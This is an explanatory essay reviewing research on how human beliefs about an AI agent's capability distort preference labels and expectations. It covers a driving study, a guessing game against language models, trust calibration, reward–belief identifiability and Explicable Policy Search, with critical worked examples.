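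Dandekar and colleagues emphasise that a labeller who expects perfection can lead a clumsy agent to walk too close to the cliffs. Their results support this, but in this grid, underrating a perfect agent did more harm. Every wrong belief about the agent with no random actions lowered its return by at least 4.4, while overrating the clumsier agents lowered theirs by at most 3.6. Overrating would presumably do relatively more harm if falling off a cliff carried a larger penalty.

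### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues had programmed the simulated labeller to use the belief-based formula. To test whether real people's preferences also depend on what they think an agent can do, the researchers ran an online study with a simulated self-driving car. One group of participants first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. For example, it overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

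Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. Dandekar and colleagues then randomly dropped eight of these to leave 46 in each group. They kept only the answers given with extremely high confidence and averaged them for each person.

The three groups differed significantly overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving significantly more than the other group that had watched a video (p = 0.015). The size of this difference, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

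The result supports the idea that people's preferences depend on how capable they think the car is, but there are other possible explanations. Seeing a crash may make people think about danger in general, so that they care more about safety whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues also asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and a language model rated the answers of those who had seen the crash as expressing more concern about safety. This suggests that the video changed their view of the car, though some may just have been describing what they saw. Keeping only the most confident answers is another weakness, because the videos may have affected which answers people felt confident about.

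The study also doesn't show that anyone's belief was biased. The participants' labels didn't train a car, so there was no final driving policy whose performance could show whether they had expected too much or too little.

### Playing against language models

Games offer one such test, because a player's move can show what she expects from her opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in April 2024. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. Tied players share the prize.

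The target can't be higher than 67, so there is no point in choosing a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't be higher than about 44, and so on. A player who continues this reasoning eventually arrives at zero, the game's equilibrium, where nobody can do better by switching. In practice, people usually choose much higher numbers, because they stop after a few steps or expect others to.

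The students played against two other students, then against ChatGPT and Claude, without learning any results in between. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the language models (p = 0.004). Half of them chose a lower number against the models, and 38 per cent chose a higher one. The number of students who chose zero rose from 3 to 11.

Six of these 11 said the models could reason their way to zero or would already know the game. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize. This second explanation is partly a belief about the models' reward, not just their reasoning ability. It is also odd, because the prize is the same size however many people share it, and players who all chose 25 would share it too.

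Both models in fact chose 50. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and neither worked through the steps to zero. The students who expected flawless reasoning were therefore wrong, but it didn't cost them anything. If a student chooses x and both opponents choose 50, then

target = 2/3 × (x + 50 + 50) / 3 = 2(x + 100) / 9

For x below 50, the student wins if the target is below the midpoint between x and 50:

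2(x + 100) / 9 < (x + 50) / 2, which simplifies to x > −10

Every number from 0 to 49 therefore wins. A student who chooses 0 faces a target of about 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. If the models had also chosen 0, as she expected, she would have shared the prize and received £1 instead of £3.

The same calculation shows that zero always wins or ties if both opponents choose the same number. A student who only expected the two models to answer alike would therefore have had a good reason to choose zero, even if she thought they reasoned badly. This makes a choice of zero weaker evidence than it might seem that a student thought the models were capable.

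The students always played against people first, so they may have chosen lower numbers against the models simply because they had had more time to think. In one of the four sessions, the three-person game in question was also the first game the students played. Without that session, the difference in averages falls from 6 to about 4 and is no longer significant (p = 0.153), though this may be partly because the sample is smaller. The increase in zeros is also only marginally significant (p = 0.066). Barak and Costa-Gomes found that students who had shown strong strategic reasoning were more likely to choose zero against the models, but they give the size of this group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

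Expecting a model to play perfectly may be more reasonable in some games than in others. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six later models at rock-paper-scissors against programs that followed fixed rules. One program repeated its move after winning and, after losing, switched to the move that would have beaten its last one. Against this program, the models won 4.5 more rounds than they lost, while people in an earlier study had finished 2 rounds ahead. Against a program with a different rule, people finished 6.4 rounds ahead and the models finished 6.4 behind. The paper reports that models trained to reason step by step could find the equilibrium in games where it was clear, but struggled when they had to work out what their opponent was thinking.

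### Judging a model from a few answers

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes over-perception, in which people overestimate what an AI system can do, from under-perception, in which they underestimate it. Studies of language models have found both. People tend to overestimate a system before they have seen it perform or after it has done something difficult, and to underestimate it after it has made a mistake that a person wouldn't make.

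In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured what people expect at the outset. They asked 203 online participants to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and to estimate after each set how well they and another player, either a person or an AI system, had done. For the AI systems, they chose language models about as accurate as the people. Participants who received no feedback still expected the AI system to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more.

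These participants couldn't have known that the experimenters had matched the scores, and their estimates might have been right for a better system. The results from participants who received feedback are stronger evidence of bias. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, then changed little. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 points above. They also expected an AI system's abilities in different subjects to be more closely related than a person's, although the real pattern was similar for both.

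People who think of ability as general draw broad conclusions from a single answer. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe how this leads to errors when people also assume that AI systems find the same things difficult as humans do. In their model, an agent's chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the difficulty of the task, so failure on an easy task is especially strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard task is especially strong evidence of high ability.

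Suppose a person thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. She believes a strong agent solves 95 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, and a weak agent solves 80 per cent of easy problems and 20 per cent of hard ones. The probability she assigns to the agent being strong should then change from 0.5 as follows.

| What she sees | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
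| Success | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Failure | 0.20 | 0.33 |

This reasoning is sensible for a schoolchild but misleading for a system for which different problems are difficult, because "easy" and "hard" describe how difficult people find the problems. If the system's chance of success is unrelated to human difficulty, a failure on an easy problem is no more informative about its ability than a failure on a hard one.

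Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems. People answered 67 per cent of them correctly and ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 per cent, but the problems that people found harder weren't any harder for ChatGPT. In one experiment, 222 participants predicted how well a person would do and 911 predicted how well ChatGPT would do. Both groups expected less success on problems that are harder for people. The slope was −0.65 for predictions about people and −0.32 for those about ChatGPT, so participants seem to have applied human difficulty to ChatGPT about half as strongly. As the model predicts, they also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after it failed an easier problem, and raised them more after it solved a harder one.

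This way of thinking can lead people to use a system for everything or nothing. In a second experiment, participants assigned two sets of problems either to people or to the AI system. People succeeded on 78 per cent of the easier set and 23 per cent of the harder one, while the system succeeded on 66 per cent of each, so the best strategy was to give it only the harder set. Participants made 60 choices and learned the result of each before deciding on a final assignment. When the system had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent of the 59 participants gave it both sets and 55 per cent chose the best strategy. When the experimenters described it as a black box, 15 per cent of the 58 participants gave it both sets and 73 per cent chose the best strategy. Those who gave it both sets had seen it do better than people on the harder problems, and apparently concluded that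 it was better at the easier ones too.

People can also underestimate an agent. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes made by Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. These answers were all equally useless, but some were closer to what the user had asked. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the 451 participants who saw understandable mistakes, 49 per cent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of the 454 who saw strange ones (p = 0.005). Both groups were judging the same chatbot, which usually gave useful answers, so the strange mistakes made it seem worse than it was. The strange mistakes also seemed to reduce the share of participants who used the chatbot, from 3.3 to 1.3 per cent, but these percentages represent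 only about 15 and 6 people.

A related bias affects predictions of what a model will choose, rather than how well it will perform. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people expected a language model's choices to resemble their own.

### When a better model leads to worse decisions

If people misjudge where a model will succeed, improving the model can lead to more wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly judges that the first model can do only arithmetic, so she gives it only arithmetic problems and gets only right answers. She sees the second model solve some advanced problems, assumes that it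 can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong.

To study how people generalise in this way, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 predictions about questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate, but for most randomly chosen pairs of questions they didn't. A program trained on the data predicted a change of belief 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. As the idea of human difficulty would suggest, it predicted that people are unlikely to change their minds about whether a model can answer a complex chemistry question if it gets a basic question about colour right, but more likely to if it gets the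 colour question wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then used the program to estimate how well people would decide when to trust eight real models. They scored each prediction as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where b is the person's belief that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the cost of trusting a wrong answer relative to the benefit of trusting a right one. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight when these mattered equally. When trusting a wrong answer was so costly that a person should rely on the model only if she was 99 per cent sure, it had the worst. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, because seeing a capable model answer one question correctly leads them to expect too much of it on others.

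The evidence for that reversal is weak. In the high-stakes comparison, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392. When α is very large, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong. Both scores correspond to an average confidence of a little over 60 per cent, so people trusted every model far too much, and GPT-4 only slightly more. The beliefs also came from the trained program, and the original participants had judged hypothetical, unnamed models. People who knew they were using GPT-4 might have started with different expectations.

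### Evidence from 2026

The models in most of these experiments are now several generations old, but uneven ability is still a problem. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that the most advanced models perform like experts on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

People may react less strongly to these failures than the earlier experiments suggest. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 participants ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 each time it succeeded. The bidding procedure gave them an incentive to bid what they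 thought that chance was worth.

More failures led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids didn't differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams (average $0.23) and failures on hard ones ($0.25, p = 0.161). Failures on easy diagrams did lower participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be (p = 0.036), so they may affect people's opinions more than their decisions. However, this effect was small and came from one of several analyses.

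The bids also seem low compared with what participants had seen. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid half a dollar times her estimate of the chance of success. By that rule, the average bids imply estimates of 54, 48 and 42 per cent, although the tool had succeeded 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time. This looks like under-perception, especially of the best version of the tool. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. They may also have wanted to avoid the effort or the risk of losing money.

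Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not need an AI system to fail in human ways, as long as they can learn when it fails. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people know what to expect from it. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, the failures followed a simple pattern, and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to notice. Language models' failures seldom follow such a simple pattern. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that feedback can't fully correct people's beliefs about what AI systems can do, because the systems' true capability is hard to learn.

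## Telling the sources of bias apart

The delivery robot's owner expects it to take the long dry route with probability 0.95. At β = 1, this means she values that route 3 higher than the short icy one. At least three different owners could have this expectation.

- **One misjudges the risk.** She thinks the robot has a 0.5 chance of getting stuck on the short route, so she values it at 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
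- **One dislikes the route.** She knows the chance is 0.1, but she doesn't want the robot on the short route, perhaps because it passes a school. She assumes that the robot's reward function includes a penalty of 4 for this, and values the route at 0.9 × 10 − 1 − 4 = 4.
- **One overweights the risk.** She knows the chance is 0.1 and has the robot's reward function right, but she weighs the chance as if it were 0.5. She also arrives at 4.

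All three value the long route at 7, so they would give the same answers with the same probabilities for any β. We could not tell them apart from any number of icy days with the same parcel.

### Changing one thing at a time

Other situations do separate them. The table gives the probability that each owner expects the long route at β = 1.

| Situation | Misjudges the risk | Dislikes the route | Overweights the risk |
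|---|---|---|---|
| Icy day, arriving worth 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No ice | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Icy day, arriving worth 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Icy day, after she learns that the risk is 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Without ice, the short route is worth 9 to the two owners who were worried about the risk, but only 5 to the one who dislikes the route. A less valuable parcel also separates them, because it makes the risk matter less and leaves the dislike unchanged. To distinguish misjudging the risk from overweighting it, we can ask the owners what the risk is. The owner who misjudges it will say 0.5, and the one who overweights it will say 0.1.

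Each test has to change only one thing. If the owner dislikes driving on ice rather than the route itself, removing the ice removes both the risk and what she dislikes. Spiked tyres would be a better test for her, because they remove the risk but leave the ice.

The tests also distinguish only between explanations that somebody has thought of. A fourth owner might believe that the robot takes a wrong turn four times in nine at the end of the short route, and that its route planner allows for this. She estimates its chance of arriving as 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. With the ice gone, she still expects the long route with probability 0.92, so she looks like someone who dislikes the short route.

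The owner may also know something that the program doesn't. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from sequences of choices. They usually assume that a person's choices look random only because she can see things the researcher can't. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that when a model omits part of the situation, the learned reward can include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints.

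### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann consider the case where nothing limits the list of explanations. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer already knows the true dynamics and the person's policy π in every state, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Any pair of p and R with p(R) = π is consistent with what the observer knows.

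Suppose the owner drives the robot herself, taking the long route when there is ice and the short one otherwise.

1. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because some planner ignores its input and always returns π. For all the observer knows, she wants the robot to get stuck.
2. The observer might therefore look for the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair.
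3. A program that generates a fitting pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to generate the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest fitting pair.
4. A few short instructions also turn the policy into any of three degenerate pairs, shown below. These are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
5. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats a reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs barely lengthen the program.

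| Planner | Reward function | The owner it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and returns π | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and follows a fixed rule |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other | Hates exactly what she does, and always does it |

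The fifth step alone shows that simplicity can't settle the matter, since we can't use it to determine whether the owner wants parcels to arrive or wants them not to. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and we can't tell from the policy who is right. The claim that the reasonable pair is more complex is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture.

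The result also depends on the programming language. In a suitably contrived language, the true pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. A contrived language wouldn't help much in finding the true pair, because we would already need to know the pair to choose a language that favours it.

Observing more environments doesn't solve the problem either. If a person plans perfectly, watching her in enough environments can remove most of the ambiguity about her reward function. But if her planner is unknown, a fixed rule can explain her behavior in every environment. When the ice melts and the owner switches to the short route, the rule "long on ice, otherwise short" explains this as well as a belief about risk does. The tests in the previous section work only if we assume that the person pursues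 something in a roughly sensible way. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

Their poker example shows how a difference in beliefs can hide a difference in rewards. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe she will win because her hand is strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe she will lose because he seems confident. We could tell which by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, if we assume that she acts to get what she wants.

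### When we know how she computes

Gong and Zhang, whose GeReL method estimates a person's rewards and beliefs from her ratings, reply that this result applies only when the computation is also unknown. In the formula expectation = C(reward function, believed dynamics), an unrestricted C can map any inputs to any expectation, but a fixed C maps each pair of inputs to one expectation.

They are right about this, and Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, since they say we need assumptions like fixing C. GeReL assumes that a person works out the best policy and then softens it. This rules out someone who follows a fixed rule or always does what she hates, but it also rules out the owner who overweights the risk, who could easily exist. GeReL would have to attribute her answers to a false belief or a dislike.

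Fixing C doesn't separate those two explanations. Let p be the chance of getting stuck that the owner believes in, and d her extra penalty for the short route. Her expectation shows only that

10 × (1 − p) − 1 − d = 4, which simplifies to 10p + d = 5

She may believe the risk is 0.1 and have a dislike of 4, believe it is 0.3 and have a dislike of 2, or believe it is 0.5 and have no dislike. Gong and Zhang concede that this ambiguity remains.

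If the reward can be any function of states and actions, the data may reveal nothing at all about beliefs. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and we guess that her reward function is

R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

If the reward for each action is log π(a | s), every state has a value of log 1 = 0 in the equations behind inverse soft Q-learning, because the probabilities of the person's actions add up to 1. The future then contributes nothing to Q, so Q(s, a) = log π(a | s), and the noisy-rationality formula returns exactly the behaviour we observed. This reward therefore fits the behaviour equally well under every possible belief about the dynamics. GeReL avoids this problem by building the reward function from a few features of states, which usually can't single out the action the person took.

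Even when we know the person's beliefs, discount factor and choice rule, her actions don't fully determine her reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result that the economists Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. Two reward functions R and R′ lead to the same choices exactly when

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (average of Φ(s′))

for some function Φ that depends only on the state. The change raises or lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one the person prefers.

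For example, the robot's usual reward function gives 10 for arriving and subtracts 1 for the short route or 3 for the long one. Another could give 8 for the short route, 7 for the long one, and nothing for arriving. With no discounting, the two lead to the same choices as long as the risk is 0.1. But if a blizzard raises the risk to 0.5, the long route scores higher under the usual function, by 7 to 4, while the short route still scores higher under the other.

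Sometimes the ambiguity doesn't matter. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that we can recover a quantity if every reward function that fits the choices gives it the same value. Similarly, every solution of 10p + d = 5 implies that the owner values the long route at 3 more on an icy day with this parcel. So the robot can predict what she will expect on such days without knowing which solution is true, but it can't predict what she will expect once it has spiked tyres.

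In a simulated experiment, errors in beliefs and rewards offset each other. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) simulates an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and coloured lights indicate unreliably whether a box contains any. The animal incurs a penalty for travelling between the boxes and for pressing the button that opens one, and it is wrong about how often food comes and goes. Given the structure of the task and assuming nearly optimal planning, a program estimated the animal's beliefs and penalties from 5,000 time steps.

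The estimates were close to the true values, but the program overestimated both how plentiful the animal thought the food was and the cost of pressing the button, and the effects of these errors offset each other. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with the estimated beliefs and costs, it behaved much like the first. They attributed the errors to limited data. More data should help here because the program has only a few numbers to estimate and the animal acts under many different degrees of certainty about the food, unlike an owner who faces the same icy choice every day.

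### Separating goals from beliefs

A person's actions show what she tried to do, but not whether she liked the result. If she compares clips of a robot's behaviour, she can judge the results as well. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use this to separate what people want from what they believe. They give each clip the score

score = rewards in the clip + V(last state)

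where V is the reward the person expects after the clip ends, however mistaken she is. Her probability of preferring one clip follows from the difference in scores, by the noisy-rationality formula. This resembles the belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues, but the program estimates the rewards and V as separate unknowns and doesn't require V to match the true dynamics.

If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out. Suppose we show the delivery robot's owner two completed deliveries, one by each route. The robot has arrived in both, so the risk no longer matters. An owner who misjudges or overweights the risk gives the short route a score of 9 and the long one 7, so she prefers the short one with probability 0.88. An owner who dislikes the short route gives it 5 and the long one 7, so she prefers the long one with the same probability. This comparison separates the two kinds of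 owner as well as removing the ice does, without requiring any change to the road.

Clips that end in different states give information about V. When the robot is halfway along the icy road, V is 5 for both the owner who misjudges the risk and the owner who overweights it. V combines a person's beliefs about dynamics, the ability she attributes to the robot and how she computes, so the method can separate her reward function from these three factors but can't tell the three apart.

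Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two conditions. First, some reward function must represent the person's preferences between possible futures, including uncertain ones. Second, she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines for the first to the one she imagines for the second. She must always imagine the robot following the same policy under the same dynamics, and the effects of any clip must eventually wear off. Then at least one combination of rewards and V fits all her preferences between clips, and the rewards in any combination that fits rank possible futures as she does.

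They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she highly valued the other corners too. The program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. That is far more than one person would answer for so small a grid, though these clips were short and never ended in the same square. Learning was faster when all clips did.

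The simulated people followed the assumed formula, but real people may not. Someone who watches the robot arrive safely over the ice may still think it was reckless and prefer the long route. She is judging how good each action looked when the robot took it, as in the regret model. Marklund and Van Roy show that when such a person has false beliefs about the dynamics, neither their method nor the two standard ones reliably recover her reward function. In the owner's case, the program would conclude that she dislikes the short route.

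*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) later uses the same model, which can help avoid the mistake described in the title. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person who only wants to win at chess often prefers clips in which her side captures the queen, because she expects the capture to lead to a win. A program that ignores V may learn that she values capturing queens for its own sake.

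### Adding information from elsewhere

When several explanations fit an agent's behaviour equally well, a program can still rank them by how probable they were beforehand. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes an observer who infers an agent's goal and beliefs together in this way, starting with a prior probability for each combination of goal and starting state.

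Suppose a program starts with a 90 per cent probability that the owner misjudges the risk and a 10 per cent probability that she dislikes the short route. After a thousand icy days the probabilities are unchanged, because both explanations predict her answers equally well. If she then expects the long route on a day without ice, the probability that she misjudges the risk falls to 55 per cent, and a second such day lowers it to 14 per cent. A wrong prior therefore does little lasting harm if the program observes situations where the explanations predict different answers, but without them its conclusion depends entirely on the prior. The common assumption that people's beliefs are close to the truth can also cause errors, because the program must then attribute a misjudged risk to a dislike of the route.

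Observing the owner in several environments helps only if her beliefs stay the same or change in ways we can predict. Reddy and colleagues assume her beliefs stay the same, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. But an owner who spends the test watching her robot cross the ice safely may stop misjudging the risk before the test ends.

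Reddy and colleagues learn a person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, which removes one of the unknowns. If we know that the owner doesn't dislike the short route, then d = 0 and p must be 0.5. But the program assumes that the owner computes correctly, so it would also get 0.5 for one who overweights a risk of 0.1. We can also be wrong about a reward that seems known. In the guessing game, for example, some students expected the language models to cooperate instead of trying to win.

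Asking people what they believe can separate beliefs from computation, as long as their answers reflect the beliefs they use. An owner who says the risk is 0.1 but expects the long route may be overweighting the risk, or she may be repeating a figure she has read and doesn't believe. Asking her to bet on whether the robot will get stuck might not help, because she could overweight the risk in the bet too. Letting her watch the robot cross the ice a hundred times would be more informative. If she doubted the figure, she should start to expect the short route, but if she believed it and overweights it, she should still expect the long one.

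## Acting on a biased expectation

A robot may have good evidence that its owner's expectation is wrong and still have to decide how to act. On an icy day, the delivery robot can either take the long dry route, as she expects, and give up 1 point of reward, or take the short icy route and tell her that its chance of getting stuck is only 0.1. If it is still learning from her judgements, its designers can also change the questions they ask her so that her mistake affects her answers less.

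### Meeting the expectation

Researchers call behaviour explicable when it is close to what an observer expects. Early work on explicable planning dealt with plans in which every action has a certain outcome. The robot looks for a plan that reaches its goal in reality and costs little more, in the person's model, than the plan she thinks is best. With Explicable Policy Search (EPS), Gong and Zhang extended this idea to uncertain outcomes and continuous movement. EPS looks for the policy that maximises

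average total task reward − λ × D

D = average of log [P(trajectory) / P_H(trajectory)]

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. P is its probability under the robot's policy and the true dynamics, and P_H is the probability the person assigns to it. The average is over the trajectories the robot produces. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if P and P_H match and positive otherwise. The weight λ sets how much task reward the robot will give up to be predictable.

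The owner who believes in a 0.5 chance of getting stuck expects the dry route with probability 0.95. If the robot always takes the dry route, D is log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. If it always takes the icy route, D is about 3.36, partly because she thought that route unlikely and partly because the robot gets stuck less often than she thinks. The dry route is worth 7 and the icy one 8, so a robot that must pick one route should take the dry one if λ is above about 0.3.

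### One reward for everything she expects

The robot can't calculate D directly, because it doesn't know P_H. Gong and Zhang could have estimated the person's reward function and her believed dynamics separately, as they did with GeReL, but EPS only needs a measure of how expected each trajectory is. It therefore doesn't have to determine whether the owner misjudges the ice, dislikes the route or overweights the risk.

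To learn what she expects, the robot shows her pairs of clips and asks which one she finds more expected. It then fits a surrogate reward function u to her answers to represent her expectation. The fit uses the noisy-rationality formula, where a clip's value is the sum of u over that clip.

The derivation of u takes three steps.

1. The probability she gives a trajectory is the probability of its first state, multiplied at every step by π_H(a | s) × T_H(s′ | s, a). Here π_H is the policy she expects and T_H is her believed dynamics.
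2. The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per step, apart from the first state.
3. If her probability for a trajectory is also proportional to exp(sum of u), the two sums must match, which gives

u(s, a) = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s)

Gong and Zhang also argue that u is unique, because a constant added at each step would add up differently over trajectories of different lengths and so has to be zero. This argument requires comparisons between clips of different lengths, since the constant cancels out when the lengths are equal. In practice they rescale the learned values, so λ has no fixed meaning and needs tuning for each task.

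The equation for u is flawed because its right side depends on the next state s′, but u(s, a) does not. This causes no problem if each action has only one possible outcome, since s and a then determine s′. In a stochastic setting, u has to give the same value to a safe crossing and to getting stuck, even if the person finds one much more surprising than the other. A function of only s and a cannot reproduce her probabilities exactly in that case, so the claim that u matches her expectation fails in general for the stochastic problems that EPS was meant to handle.

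This need not harm the policy search, which only uses averages. u(s, a) would only need to equal log π_H(a | s) plus the average of log T_H over the outcomes that really occur. But fitting u to comparisons doesn't guarantee that average. Suppose she was certain the robot would take an action with two equally likely outcomes, to which she gave probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. The correct average is −3.45. If she compares clips of this action with a clip she was certain of, the best-fitting value is about −1.10, so the robot underestimates how much the action will surprise her. Letting u also depend on the next state would solve the problem.

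With u in place, the reward for each step becomes

task reward + λ × (u + entropy of the true dynamics + entropy of the policy)

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. According to Gong and Zhang, the dynamics term makes the agent prefer parts of the environment where outcomes are more random. That is true of the term by itself, but the log T_H part of u is an opposing penalty. On the icy road, this penalty averages −0.69 and the entropy adds back 0.33, leaving −0.37. If the owner knew the true risk, the penalty and the entropy would cancel out. The agent therefore gains nothing from randomness that she correctly anticipates, and loses only where her beliefs are wrong.

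EPS learns all of this in a loop. It collects data with its current policy, learns the true dynamics from that data, queries the human about pairs of clips, refits u and updates the policy.

### Four navigation tasks

Gong and Zhang first tested EPS on simulated observers. In each of four tasks, an agent moved around a small map, receiving a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 100 for falling into a pit. They compared EPS with an agent trained only on task reward, an agent trained only on the observer's expectations, and policy shaping, which multiplies the action probabilities of two such agents. The table gives average returns over 100 runs.

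| Observer's false belief | EPS | Task reward only | Expectations only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent easily falls into a nearby pit | 95.53 | 97.46 | 74.51 | 93.91 |
| 2. The same, with a way round on each side | 94.07 | 95.65 | 23.28 | 95.55 |
| 3. It slips on ice and copes with sand (it copes with ice and gets stuck in sand) | 96.80 | 94.47 | −50.76 | −178.76 |
| 4. The same, but it can cross sand slowly | 92.37 | 93.27 | 26.52 | 90.11 |

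In the first two tasks, the EPS agent detoured around the pit, which neither the observer's expected policy nor the task-only agent did. In the fourth task, it took the sandy road to meet the observer's expectation and lost about one point.

The third task matters most because the agent was right not to do what the observer expected. She expected it to take the sandy road, where it would have got stuck, but EPS took the icy one. Policy shaping failed badly because it multiplies two policies together. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the product favours neither action.

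EPS has no rule for when to go against people's expectations. It took the ice because the sand would have lowered its return so much. Even at λ = 2.8, the highest value in the comparison, D would have had to be more than 50 points lower on the sandy road to make up for a return like that of the expectations-only agent. Gong and Zhang show in their appendix that a higher λ moves the behaviour closer to the expectation in all four tasks. They chose λ by hand, knowing what the tasks were.

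In the third task, the EPS agent earned a higher return than the task-only agent, probably because of imperfect training. The higher return can't be a benefit of respecting expectations, since the task-only agent was free to choose the same policy. When Gong and Zhang gave the observer true beliefs, the two methods performed about equally well.

They also report that EPS had the highest explicability score in every task. This score should be −D, which can't be above zero, yet most of the published scores are close to 90. Each score equals the return in the table or is slightly lower, so the scores may be returns with the penalty already subtracted. If so, the difference between an agent's return and its score shows how far the agent strayed from the expectation. EPS would then be the closest to the expectation in the first two tasks but not in the other two. In the third, its difference is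 2.08, compared with 0.03 for the agent that followed expectations alone, which is consistent with EPS defying the observer's expectation.

### A car on a sleety road

Gong and Zhang ran a test with real people, using the simulated car that 12 of 14 participants had expected to brake effectively on sleet. In the test, the car in front of it brakes suddenly. These participants also rated the importance of four aspects of driving, and Gong and Zhang built the task reward from these ratings. Distance to the car in front was rated highest, at 4.57 out of 5.

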